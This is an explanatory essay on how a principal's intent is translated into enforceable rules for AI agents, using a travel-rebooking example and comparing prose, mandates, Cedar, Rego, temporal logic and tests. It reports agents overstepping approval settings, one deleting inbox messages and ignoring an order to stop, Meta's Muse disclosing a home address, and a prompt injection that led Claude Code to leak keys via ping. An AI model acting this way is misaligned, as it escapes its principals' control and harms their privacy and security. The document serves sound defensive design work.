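# Turning a principal's intent into rules for AI agents: what formal specifications lose and how they drift from what was meant

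## What it means to turn intent into a governance input

Turning intent into a governance input means expressing what someone wants from an AI agent in a form that software can check before the agent acts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" for a system that joins a large language model to other components so that it can call and run external tools. An agent can cancel a plane ticket, buy a new one and email the hotel, whereas a chatbot asked about flights returns a list. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal.

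An agent's governance system is the software and people that allow, block, escalate or log its actions. Escalation means passing a decision to a human or a higher authority instead of acting. The system may include a policy engine, a program outside the agent that compares each proposed action with fixed rules and permits or denies it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products. Sixteen had settings that limit what the agent can reach, 15 asked the user to approve individual operations, and 14 accepted written policies. All of these controls depend on knowing whose agent is acting. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) divides this problem into identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation, which limits how much authority passes to the agent.

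A policy engine cannot apply a principal's wish as it stands. The engine receives the operation, amount, recipient and time of a proposed action as data. It can test whether the amount is below 200, but not whether a traveller would be happy with the flight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit, names no acceptable airports, and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see identity documents.

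A second language model could judge each of the agent's actions against the principal's plain-language request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says that plain language suits non-experts and carries nuance that formal rules miss, but is too imprecise to be the only policy mechanism. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the judge the same way. They found that none of the 21 products they studied checks actions against the user's prompt this way. That count may make the industry look better than it is. When Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, it approved the creation of an email draft by itself under a setting labelled "Needs approval", and when they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from the prompt. A model judge also has to pick its own spending ceiling when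 the request doesn't state one.

Some evidence suggests that writing the purpose down helps even when a model does the checking. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) had a detector sort requests into legitimate, out of scope, abusive and malicious. Its average F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 45% when it had only the agent's raw configuration and context, and 79% when it had an explicit profile of the agent's purpose and limits. The team built both the profiles and the benchmark, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings.

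### What one travel request leaves unsaid

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the example of an employee's request: "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." An assistant who has booked this person's travel for years could probably carry it out, but anyone else would need more information. Which trip is it? When does the meeting start now, and how long before it must the traveller land? Does the return flight move too? How much more may the new ticket cost? May the agent buy it, or only place a hold on the fare? Who has to approve a trip abroad?

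Armesto and Kolb propose filling such gaps with a structured record of what the task means, which evidence counts, which methods the agent may use and who holds authority. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, and both authors are executives at a software company. It shows what a fuller request could contain, but not whether writing one is worth the effort.

### Intent, instruction, authorisation, specification

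Intent is what the principal wants done and wants avoided, including what nobody said. An instruction is the words the principal gives. Authorisation is what the agent may do on the principal's behalf under the policy in force. A specification is the checkable form that a governance system judges actions against. Two kinds of document often come between them. A record of intent is the written account that comes before any checkable rule. A mandate records what the agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that the principal creates the mandate by an act of authorisation and can revoke it.

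Writers do not agree on this vocabulary. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, call the stated request "expressed intent" and deliberately exclude the user's unobservable state of mind, so their scheme has no term for an unstated wish. The distinctions matter because any two of the four can differ.

An agent can follow an instruction and miss its intent. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. Both results fit the wording of the request. Similarly, an agent told to rebook a trip has followed the instruction even if the new flight lands an hour after the traveler's meeting starts.

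An agent can also serve the intent without authority. Suppose the vendor has moved the meeting abroad, and the agent buys a flight the traveller would gladly take, although company policy requires approval for foreign travel. The opposite happened to Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in September 2026. Muse had permission to act but did something he didn't intend. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse accepted an offer and gave a stranger Robb's home address, and the buyer turned up late at night. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first gave the agent access, and his profile held the pickup address, but he had assumed Muse would still check with him first.

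In customer service, an agent's instructions come from the customer, but its authorisation comes from the company, which is the principal. Michael and Roesner point out that a customer's intent must not determine that customer's own permissions. An agent can also be authorised to do something it was not instructed to do. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent holds credentials for both reading and bulk export, and a user asks it to summarise this period's records. The agent is authorised to export the records, but nobody asked it to. *Bounded Agents* (2026) separates the question of whether the principal may take an action from whether that action is relevant to the declared task. As a safeguard, both its design and Zhu and Wang's let the task statement narrow the agent's standing authority but never widen it.

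An instruction may have no specification behind it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then started deleting messages from her real inbox and ignored her order to stop. The instruction to confirm was only text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

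A user's authorisation can also fail to reach the specification. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analyses 22 runs in which a checking system raised a false alarm. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in free text, but the allowlist of approved recipients did not draw on free text.

That leaves intent and specification, the pair on which everything else here turns.

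### The intended set and the permitted set

An agent in a given situation has a set of available actions. The intended set, I, contains the ones the principal would accept. The permitted set, S, contains the ones the specification allows the agent to take without asking. Armesto and Kolb describe an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time, so holding a fare and buying it are different actions even when the itinerary is the same.

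The specification is too loose if S contains actions outside I (the set S minus I), and too tight if I contains actions outside S (the set I minus S). One rule can have both faults. Michael and Roesner imagine a product that blocks passport details from being sent to any website except a recognised airline's. This rule is too tight for a user who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for a user who never wants the details shared.

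Suppose the travel agent finds ten possible rebookings for a traveller with a 3 p.m. meeting. The rule permits a domestic flight in the same cabin that lands by 2 p.m. and costs at most $200 more than the original. Seven of the ten satisfy the rule, while the traveller would accept six of the ten.

| | Traveller would accept | Traveller would not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule permits | 5 | 2 (too loose) | 7 |
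| Rule forbids | 1 (too tight) | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

One of the two loose errors is a flight that lands at 1.50 p.m. at an airport ninety minutes from the vendor's office. The other is a non-refundable fare, a poor purchase when the vendor has already moved the meeting once. The tight error is the flight the traveller would have picked, which costs $210 more and lands at nine in the morning. Comparing the totals, seven permitted flights and six acceptable ones, would suggest one error when there are three. Counting errors also treats them as equal, though a wasted non-refundable ticket may be far worse than an unnecessary refusal.

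Adding a condition to the rule can only shrink S, so it never creates a loose error but may create tight ones. For example, requiring refundable fares would remove one bad flight, along with any good flight that is non-refundable.

Some rule formats cannot match the principal's intent, however carefully the principal chooses. Yan had participants set one rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence. Three of these (spending money, sending or publishing, and deleting) included both actions the assigned task required and actions outside it, so "allow" would permit too much and "never" would block required actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which is sensible given the options but postpones every decision it covers.

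### Enforcing a specification and having the right one

Perfect enforcement means the system blocks every action outside S and allows every action inside it, regardless of I. In the travel example, a flawless policy engine would still produce all three errors, and its logs would show no violation.

Lahiri makes the corresponding distinction for software between a specification, which describes what code should do, and verification, which checks that the code does it. Even a mathematical proof covering every possible input shows only that the code meets the specification.

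Robb's experience with Muse included a failure of each kind. The permission he had granted appears to have covered sharing the address. *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Meta's review found no breach of the privacy rules in place. The Los Angeles Times reports that, on another item, Muse seemingly suggested Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, and that Meta acknowledged an error. Stricter enforcement would have protected the price but not the address, because the permission Muse followed was itself wrong.

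Zhu and Wang measured something close to this gap. Their system turns each request into a short-lived certificate that limits what the agent can do for that task. A certificate can never exceed the organisation's standing permissions, but it can still allow more than the user asked for. Across 306 trials on synthetic tasks, the system completed no unsafe action. It did accept unsafe authority at rates of 9% to 27%, depending on the run, but only in drafts that it did not execute. Zhu and Wang identify the precision of the certificates, rather than enforcement, as the main remaining bottleneck.

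### Translation loss and drift

The mismatch between I and S can arise at two different times. Translation loss is the mismatch already present when someone writes the specification. The three errors among the ten bookings are translation loss because the rule was already wrong about those three flights on the day the company approved it.

Drift happens when the difference between S and I grows after the rule is approved. Suppose the vendor moves the meeting again, to noon, and nobody edits the rule. Two of the five good flights that the rule permits land after twelve, so the traveller no longer wants them. S still contains seven flights, but I shrinks from six to four, so loose errors rise from two to four and total errors from three to five. S can also change. For example, when the agent gains a new tool, an old permission to "send messages" may cover a channel that nobody had in mind.

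Translation loss and drift need different remedies. More careful drafting reduces translation loss but does little about drift, such as when a meeting moves next month. To deal with drift, a principal needs some way to notice the change and revisit the rule.

Some of the security literature uses "drift" differently. Copty and colleagues define "intent drift" as behaviour by the agent that violates a fixed profile of its purpose. They assume that the policies and configurations behind the profile are authentic, but state that this does not guarantee that those sources are complete or that the profile represents them correctly.

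### Who can say what the intended set contains

All of this arithmetic relied on a traveller who said yes or no to each of ten flights. A real governance system rarely has such a list. The principal cannot write one in advance because, as Wang and colleagues observe, new sub-goals turn up during a task and outside conditions change. No one else can supply it either. Lahiri writes that for software specifications there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and Wang and colleagues reach the same view about whether an agent's action fits the user's goals. Validation methods can reveal mismatches, but someone has to ask the principal which side of the mismatch is wrong.

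Principals often find the answer only when they see a case. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the shared elements of two lists. The user agrees when the system proposes that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], but says no when it proposes that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user wanted each shared element once, which the original request hadn't specified. Robb gave his rule even later, after the buyer had come and gone. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes him telling Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me."

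However, answers about cases are not fully reliable evidence of intent. In Yan's study, 148 actions outside the assigned task went ahead under the participants' own rules, and participants had reviewed and approved 133 of them. Fatigue does not obviously explain this, because these participants saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average) than those who had to approve every action (18). They may have approved the actions without much thought, or they may have found them useful. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it scored actions against an assigned task in a simulated day, and the participants had no trips or inboxes of their own at stake.

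## Recording what the principal meant

A principal cannot approve or reject every possible action in advance, so a record of intent has to hold more general information that someone can later turn into rules. Armesto and Kolb call producing such a record "intent compilation", by analogy with a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Unlike a compiler, which starts from explicit code, intent compilation starts from goals, roles and assumptions that people have only partly spelled out.

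Armesto and Kolb have not tested the framework, but they outline a test of whether a fuller record prevents more of an agent's unauthorised actions than extra computing time does, on tasks such as changing software or booking travel. Until someone runs that test, the framework is mainly useful as a checklist.

### Four contracts and a delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb divide the record into four parts, which they call contracts. The semantic contract covers what the task means, including what counts as success and which interpretations to rule out. The evidentiary contract covers which sources the agent may rely on and how recent they must be. The procedural contract covers the permitted method: tools, tests, stopping conditions and ways to undo a step. The institutional contract covers authority, including whose approval an action needs and what the agent must log.

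Each contract can fail while the other three are satisfied. For example, an agent might find a suitable flight by an approved method and have the authority to hold it, but rely on an outdated travel policy.

For each contract, Armesto and Kolb define a closure gap, which is the probability that the contract is still too incomplete for the actions under consideration:

closure gap = 1 − Pr(contract is sufficiently specified | contracts and history so far)

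If there is a 70% chance that the record contains enough information about what the task means, the semantic gap is 0.3. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so a system has to estimate it from signs such as repeated clarifying questions, conflicting sources or refused permissions. Armesto and Kolb accept that these estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed.

Keeping the gaps separate helps because they call for different responses. If the meeting time is missing, the agent should ask for it. If the travel policy is out of date, the agent should fetch the current one, and if nobody has approved a foreign trip, it should escalate. Searching through more flights solves none of these problems. Armesto and Kolb hypothesise that closing the largest gap helps more than further search when a task is very open, and that further search helps more when the task is already well defined.

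The delegation envelope is the set of actions the agent may take on its own. If A is the set of available actions, the envelope is:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here σ, ε, π and ι are the tests that follow from the semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional contracts, and ∧ means "and". An action has to pass all four, so D is one way to build the permitted set S. Requiring all four compounds uncertainty. If each contract has a gap of 0.1 and the gaps are independent, the chance that all four are complete is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Armesto and Kolb also give a probabilistic version of the envelope, which requires more confidence for more serious actions.

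Checking actions one at a time can still miss a problem with their combination. A company might let an employee draft a payment instruction or approve a payment, but forbid one person from doing both in the same workflow. The envelope for a sequence of actions therefore needs extra conditions on the whole sequence.

### The travel request as a full record

The table below shows the entries for "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting," taken from Armesto and Kolb. Armesto and Kolb do not specify who would fill in each entry, so the last column lists plausible sources.

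| Contract | Entry in the record | In the request? | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Rebook travel after a meeting change | Yes | Traveller |
| Semantic | Identity of the traveller, booking and destination | No | Booking system |
| Semantic | Arrive before the meeting starts; ask if the time is missing | No | Traveller or vendor |
| Semantic | Same cabin unless approved | No | Traveller or employer |
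| Evidentiary | Current booking record and travel policy; airline inventory under 15 minutes old | No | Employer |
| Evidentiary | Policy overrides preference | No | Employer |
| Procedural | Retrieve the booking, check policy, search, hold a fare if allowed, draft a notice; release the hold if escalation fails | No | Employer or developer |
| Institutional | Act alone if the trip is domestic, in the same cabin and at most 200 dearer | No | Employer |
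| Institutional | Escalate if the trip is international, more than 200 dearer or a visa risk | No | Employer |
| Institutional | Keep logs for 365 days | No | Employer |

The traveller supplied one of the ten entries. Most of the others are the employer's rules, so calling the whole record the traveller's intent would be misleading. The traveller might gladly pay 210 more for a better flight.

This fairly detailed record still has gaps. The 200 has no currency, and it is unclear whether an airline's change fee counts towards it. A flight that lands at 2.59 p.m. would count as arriving before a 3 p.m. meeting, even though it leaves no time to get there. In Armesto and Kolb's prose description, the agent asks about a fare increase close to the cap, but their structured version has a single cut-off at 200, so the agent would accept an increase of 199 without asking.

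The agent is also not allowed to buy the ticket without approval, though it may hold a fare and draft a notice. The traveller asked for a rebooked trip but gets a temporary hold, and somebody has to complete the booking before the hold expires.

The record's main benefit is that it makes missing information visible. The entry for the meeting time includes an instruction to ask for the time if nobody has supplied it. Given only the original sentence, a model could pick a time without anyone noticing.

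### Three possible authors

Someone has to fill in the other nine entries. The principal can approve them, the agent can declare its own purpose, or a model can infer what the principal wants.

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a record that a person approves. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document rather than an adopted standard, for use with OAuth, a common standard for letting one application use another on someone's behalf. The agent submits a description of its task, with a goal, target resources and an expiry date. A server works out which permissions the task needs and shows them to the approver. If the approver accepts, the server stores cryptographic hashes of the task description and the permissions, which are short fingerprints that reveal later changes.

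Such a record is good evidence that a named person accepted specific permissions, but weaker evidence that those permissions match the goal. McGuinness acknowledges that nothing guarantees this match, so he requires the server to show the approver the permissions as well as the goal. In his example, an agent has to reconcile a quarter's invoices and post adjustments under $500, and one success criterion is that every adjustment refers to a source invoice. The sample permissions limit the invoice dates and the amount of each adjustment, but they don't mention source invoices, because success criteria are only for people to read. The agent could therefore post a $400 adjustment with no source invoice and stay within its permissions. Signed payment mandates likewise show that someone consented to the terms, but not that the terms were right. People may also consent without much thought, which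 is one possible reading of Yan's results.

In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, another Internet-Draft, Sato (2026) has the agent write the record. Before each action, the agent submits the action it wants to take, the goal, its basis for choosing the action and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate component logs this declaration before deciding whether to allow the action. The component later checks that the agent performed the requested action, but it compares only the action's name and ignores the goal. If the agent declares that it is buying a plane ticket to get the traveller to a meeting on time, then books a flight that lands an hour too late, the check still passes because the agent did buy a ticket.

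Sato accepts that a declaration is not proof and that a compromised agent may submit a false one. But an honest agent that misunderstood the request will also declare the wrong goal and then act consistently with it. Catching this requires a standard that the agent did not write. One of Sato's sample rules relies on the agent's word even more directly, by allowing a payment if the agent labels its reason "instruction". The agent is supposed to identify the source of the instruction, but the rule checks only the label.

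An agent's declaration is therefore evidence of what the agent claimed it was about to do. It helps reviewers investigate a bad outcome, and they can also compare it with a record from the principal. If the traveller wanted to move only the outbound flight and the agent declares that it is moving both, a reviewer can spot the mismatch before the agent changes anything.

The third option is for a model to infer the record. In the Microsoft article *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, Copty, Haiby and Hen (2026) write that user intent is typically inferred from the request and its context. For example, an agent given the query "Weather now" has to work out that the user wants the current local weather. Inference saves the user effort and is often right, but the result shows how one model read the request, and another model might read it differently. McGuinness warns that a server which generates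 permissions from free text, or with a model's help, cannot guarantee the same result twice. He recommends that the server disclose this and keep the inputs for later review.

These roles can overlap. In the IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), the agent describes its proposed actions in natural language, and a human or an AI decides whether to accept them. If an AI accepts the proposal, the record may look approved even though no person has seen it. Each entry should therefore name its author and its approver.

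### Why a declared purpose should only narrow permission

The design in *Bounded Agents* limits the damage from a wrong record. Whoever starts a session declares its intent in advance: an objective, the permitted resources and actions, and anything the agent must not touch. The model does not infer this declaration and cannot change it. The system accepts the declaration only if its resources and actions lie within the agent's existing permissions. If a traveller's agent may use airline and hotel sites, the traveller can restrict a session to airline sites but cannot add the payroll system.

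The agent may then take only the actions that both its existing permissions and the declared intent allow. A mistaken declaration can block useful actions, but it cannot give the agent access to a new resource or a new type of action. This makes it safer to use a record from an unreliable author, such as a model that inferred the principal's intent.

The one exception concerns pairs of actions that the system forbids within a session, such as reading documents and sending external messages, because together they could leak confidential data. If the declared intent explicitly authorises both actions, the system lifts the ban on that pair. A careless declaration could allow a combination that the system would otherwise block. The exception does not apply to longer forbidden sequences.

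*Bounded Agents* includes tests that insert malicious actions into an agent's work. Checking actions against the declared intent reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation, such as adding false calendar events, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Across all attack types, 18 attacks still succeeded, and 14 of them used the same type of action as the user's task. A declaration that permits creating calendar events must also describe the user's event for the check to distinguish it from the attacker's.

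The whole system, which includes the intent check, also lowered agents' completion rate on users' tasks by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and 13.9 without. It is unclear how well the results apply to declarations that people write. Each test domain needed its own keywords for parsing intent, which suggests that software produced the declarations.

### Several principals, one record

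An agent at work often answers to more than one party. Copty and colleagues distinguish four layers of intent. Organisational intent is the company's policies and legal duties, role-based intent is the agent's job there, developer intent is the purpose the agent was built for, and user intent is the current request. When these conflict, they take priority in that order. They recommend that the agent refuse or escalate a request that conflicts with the organisation or the role, and ask for clarification if a permitted request is unclear. The article is guidance and does not test this order.

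One of its examples is a travel assistant that helps customers plan trips to France but whose role doesn't allow it to make bookings or handle payments. Even if a traveller clearly asked it to rebook a trip, it would have to refuse or escalate.

Many apparent conflicts can be resolved without choosing between the parties. If the company caps the fare increase at 200 and the traveller refuses overnight flights, the agent can look for a flight that satisfies both. The order of precedence matters when no flight does. For example, if the company insists on the cheapest fare and that fare is for an overnight flight, the company prevails. If someone then merges the two positions into one record, it will contain only "book the cheapest fare". If the company later relaxes its rule, nobody reading the record will know to avoid overnight flights.

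Merging also hides who can change a limit. "Same cabin" could be a personal preference, which the traveller can waive, or a company rule, which only the company can waive. In Armesto and Kolb's record, the cabin limit appears in both the semantic and institutional contracts, without an owner in either.

They use "misdelegation" for cases where a system gets the authority wrong or infers it from the wrong principal. This can easily happen when agents pass work to each other. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* separates the delegator, who assigns a task, from the principal. If the traveller's agent asks a second agent to change the hotel, the first agent is the delegator, but the traveller is still the principal. A record that names only the delegator would let the first agent approve things that only the traveller has the authority to approve.

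It is therefore better to store each principal's entries separately and apply the order of precedence only when the agent proposes an action. Current proposals do not fully support this. McGuinness allows one accountable approver per record and leaves approval by several people to later work. A manager can approve a trip on the traveller's behalf, but the record is then evidence of what the manager accepted.

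### Reasons and rejected readings

A record should also contain the reason for each limit and any interpretation the principal has rejected. The travel request already includes a reason: the vendor moved the meeting. If the vendor then cancels the meeting, the rules about cabin and fare would still allow a booking, but anyone who knows the reason can see that the trip is pointless. If the traveller has explained that the return flight shouldn't change, the record can list "move both flights" as a wrong interpretation so that the next agent doesn't try it. Armesto and Kolb include forbidden interpretations in the semantic contract, although their travel example has none.

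Recording reasons takes people's time. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring this in seconds of human attention per authorised action, and they warn that an overly burdensome record can make a system unusable or shift work to reviewers. Recording reasons can also compromise privacy. A traveller may want an early flight home because of a medical appointment, and the travel record's logs are kept for a year. Sato bans personal information from the goal and reasoning fields, which would exclude many of the reasons people have. A loosely worded reason could also become a source of authority. McGuinness forbids servers to derive permissions from success criteria or a stated purpose, and reasons need the same restriction.

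None of these proposals includes a measurement of whether recording reasons or rejected readings leads to better rules, so it makes sense to record them where doing so takes little effort. A company writes its travel policy once and applies it to every trip, so explaining the 200 limit adds almost no work per booking. A traveller with one trip to change should only have to choose between readings that would lead to different bookings, such as moving the return flight too or leaving it as it is.

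## Choosing a form for the specification

Once someone has recorded what the principal meant, they need to put the record into a form that a governance system can check. There are five main options. Prose leaves the record as ordinary text and relies on a model to interpret it. A typed mandate is a signed record with fixed fields, such as a merchant and a product. Access-control rules permit or deny one request at a time, and programmers write them in languages such as Amazon's Cedar or Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent. Temporal logic describes the order in which events may happen. Tests, or examples, pair particular situations with the right decision. (Reward functions, which score outcomes, are another form, but they shape a model during training and don't approve its individual actions.)

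| Form | What it can express | Who can read it | What checks it | What it cannot hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Anything the principal can put into words | Anyone | A language model | A single fixed meaning |
| Typed mandate | Values for the fields its designers chose | Most people, if an app displays it well | Ordinary code run by a merchant or payment firm | A wish with no matching field |
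| Cedar or Rego rule | Conditions on the data in one request | Programmers | A policy engine | Earlier events, unless other software keeps track of them |
| Temporal logic | Order and timing of events | People trained in logic, who still misread it at times | A monitor that reads a log of events | Anything that the log leaves out |
| Tests or examples | A judgement about a particular case | Anyone, one case at a time | A test program | The answer for a case not on the list |

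### One clause in five forms

The travel record contains the clause "Arrive before the meeting starts; ask if the time is missing."

If a rule stays in prose, a model reads the clause as it stands. This keeps every word but leaves the meaning open to interpretation. One model might accept a flight that lands at 2.50 p.m. for a 3 p.m. meeting, while another might require an hour's margin. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that a model acting as the gate has no formal specification of what it will allow. Nobody can therefore prove that it will apply the policy consistently.

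A typed mandate has room only for what its designers anticipated. One example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 for purchases made by agents. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two constraints on a purchase: a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items. Neither covers arrival times, so the agent has to find suitable flights first and then list them:

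```
{ "type": "checkout.line_items",
  "items": [ {
    "id": "new-outbound-flight",
    "acceptable_items": [              // the merchant compares only the IDs
      { "id": "XA101", "title": "Lands 9.00 a.m." },
      { "id": "XA115", "title": "Lands 1.50 p.m." } ],
    "quantity": 1 } ] }
```

The mandate no longer includes the meeting or the instruction to ask. The merchant can confirm that the agent chose one of the two flights, but not that either arrives in time. If the airline adds a better flight tomorrow, the mandate excludes it.

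Cedar can compare the two times directly:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"hold_fare", resource)
when {
  context has meetingStart &&               // is the time known?
  resource.landing < context.meetingStart   // does the flight land first?
};
```

Here `principal` is Cedar's word for whoever makes the request, which in this case is the agent. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so a missing meeting time leads to a refusal when the traveller wanted a question. The software around Cedar could turn the refusal into a question, but nothing in this rule tells it to. Rego can preserve the distinction, because a Rego rule may return any value:

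```
package travel
default decision := "deny"
decision := "ask"   if not input.meeting_start
decision := "allow" if input.landing < input.meeting_start
```

Both rules accept whatever meeting time comes with the request. If the agent guessed the time, or took it from an email that the vendor has since corrected, the comparison still works and the rule still permits the hold. Neither rule records where the time came from or whether it is still current.

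Temporal logic can cover part of that by requiring a confirmation first:

```
ALWAYS, for every flight f that lands at time a:
  hold(f, a)  →  for some time t:
                   a < t                                 // lands before the meeting
                   AND ((NOT moved) SINCE confirmed(t))  // no change since confirmation
```

The formula permits a hold only if someone has confirmed the meeting time and the vendor hasn't moved the meeting since. It doesn't require the agent to ask, so an agent that never asks and never holds a fare satisfies it. Adding "the agent eventually asks" would create that requirement, but a monitor couldn't detect a violation while the task is unfinished, because the agent might still ask later. A deadline such as "within ten minutes" solves this, and some temporal logics can express deadlines.

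The last option is a list of examples:

| Flight lands | Meeting starts | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 p.m. | 3 p.m. | Allow |
| 3.10 p.m. | 3 p.m. | Refuse |
| 9 a.m. | Unknown | Ask |

The traveller can check each line without any training, but the examples don't state the general rule. They fit both a rule that the flight must land before the meeting and a rule that it must land at least an hour before, so an agent can't tell from them whether a 2.30 p.m. arrival is acceptable.

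Examples can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave securely and safely. Of these, 61% gave the agent no policy at all, so only the test data conveyed what it should do. Another 24% gave only broad goals. One of them, a customer-management benchmark, told the agent to decline requests for private information but didn't define "private". Two of its tasks asked almost the same question about whether a sales lead was qualified. To pass, the agent had to refuse one as a privacy violation and answer the other.

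### A rule can mention only what the system has a name for

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, formal guarantees require a policy in a language with precise semantics, and that policy typically refers to a well-defined set of actions. An operating system has such a set, since a program can affect files or the network only through a fixed list of system calls. An agent combines tools as it works and can visit any web address, so its set of possible actions is open-ended.

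The policy's concepts are also hard to formalize. "Do not share sensitive data" reads clearly, but whether data is sensitive depends on context, and a policy engine needs a field or a test that decides this. The paper calls this the grounding problem. Ideally, a formal policy would match its natural-language source on every action in every situation the agent could reach. That comparison makes sense only after someone has fixed the named concepts and what each one refers to, which the natural-language source rarely does.

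The word "arrive" creates a grounding problem in the travel clause. Booking systems supply the time a plane lands, so all the formal versions above use landing times, but the traveller meant arriving at the vendor's office. A rule for that needs an added field for the journey time from the airport. A mapping service or a person has to estimate that time, and the rule is only as accurate as the estimate.

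A missing name can also make a rule too loose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not for `ping`, which tests a network connection. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and run `ping` on an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. The developers wanted to stop data from leaving the machine, but the system relied on an incomplete list of commands.

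When Hong and colleagues wrote checks for existing agents, they had to add fields to 6 of 16 tools in an airline benchmark and 6 of 8 in a medical-records benchmark. In their example, an airline's tool for cancelling tickets took only a ticket number, so no rule could test whether the ticket belonged to the customer making the request. They added a customer ID. Since the model supplies this ID, a model that copied the owner's ID from the ticket would pass the check unless other software verified who the customer was.

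Sometimes the form is adequate, but the people writing the specification don't know enough about the subject to use it. Hong and colleagues left ten medical requirements unimplemented because these needed expert knowledge, such as the appropriate dosage units for different drugs.

### Rules about the order of events

A policy engine evaluates a Cedar or Rego rule against one request and the data that accompany it. Suppose the employer wants the agent to read the current travel policy before holding a fare. The request to hold the fare is the same whether or not the agent has read the policy, so a rule evaluated against only this request must return the same decision in both cases.

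Programmers can get around this by having other software record what happened and pass it along, for example as a field `policy_read: true`. The rule then works, but part of the specification is now in code that a reader of the rule will not see. Someone also has to decide in advance which events to record.

In temporal logic, the order is part of the rule. The travel record requires airline inventory less than 15 minutes old, which becomes:

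```
ALWAYS, for every flight f:
  hold(f)  →  ONCE[less than 15 min] refreshed(f)   // a refresh within the last 15 minutes
```

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues for this approach. It describes most existing defences as tests of single tool calls or prompts, and proposes checking the whole sequence with MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that handles data values as well as the order of events. One monitor can then serve many applications, and only the formulas differ. But the monitor needs a trustworthy log, and a rule about where data came from cannot work if the log doesn't record the data's origin.

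A monitor that acts as a gate also has to allow or block an action before its result is known. In Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), rules can refer to the outputs of earlier steps but not to the output of the current one. The traveller might want the agent to hold a fare only if the airline's reply shows no fee. A gate cannot apply that condition because the reply arrives after the decision. The agent would have to request a quote in an earlier step.

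It is unclear how often rules about order are necessary. Across three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues found 93 requirements that code could enforce, and only five needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which tracks where data go after the agent reads them. Even those five were simple, such as a rule that blocks every other tool until the customer has proved their identity. This is some evidence that most companies should start with simpler checks. But the benchmarks cover agents with a narrow range of tools, and a company that forbids one person from both drafting and approving a payment has a greater need for rules about order.

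Hong and colleagues also classed one type of ordering requirement as unenforceable. The airline agent is supposed to collect the customer's details before the trip details. Temporal logic can easily express "first A, then B", so the obstacle is probably grounding, because both steps take place in conversation and neither has to produce a tool call that a monitor could recognise.

### Can a request reveal its purpose?

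Many limits depend on why an agent acts. The traveller allows a new booking because of the meeting, and an employer may let an agent read a passport number only for buying a ticket.

Two agents might each ask to hold the same seat on the 9 a.m. flight, one for the vendor meeting and the other because a malicious web page told it to. The two requests have the same operation, flight, price and time. A policy engine that decides from these data alone has to treat them alike, whichever language its rules are written in.

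An engine can distinguish identical requests made for different purposes only if it receives other information that varies with the purpose. The agent could state its purpose in a field, but then the rule would check only the statement, which is the flaw in Sato's scheme. The engine could instead compare the request with independent facts. If the traveller's calendar shows a vendor meeting in Leeds on Tuesday, a rule can reject flights to Lisbon, but it would still accept a flight to Leeds on Tuesday that the traveller wanted for a personal visit. Most of the attacks that still succeeded in the *Bounded Agents* tests exploited this weakness.

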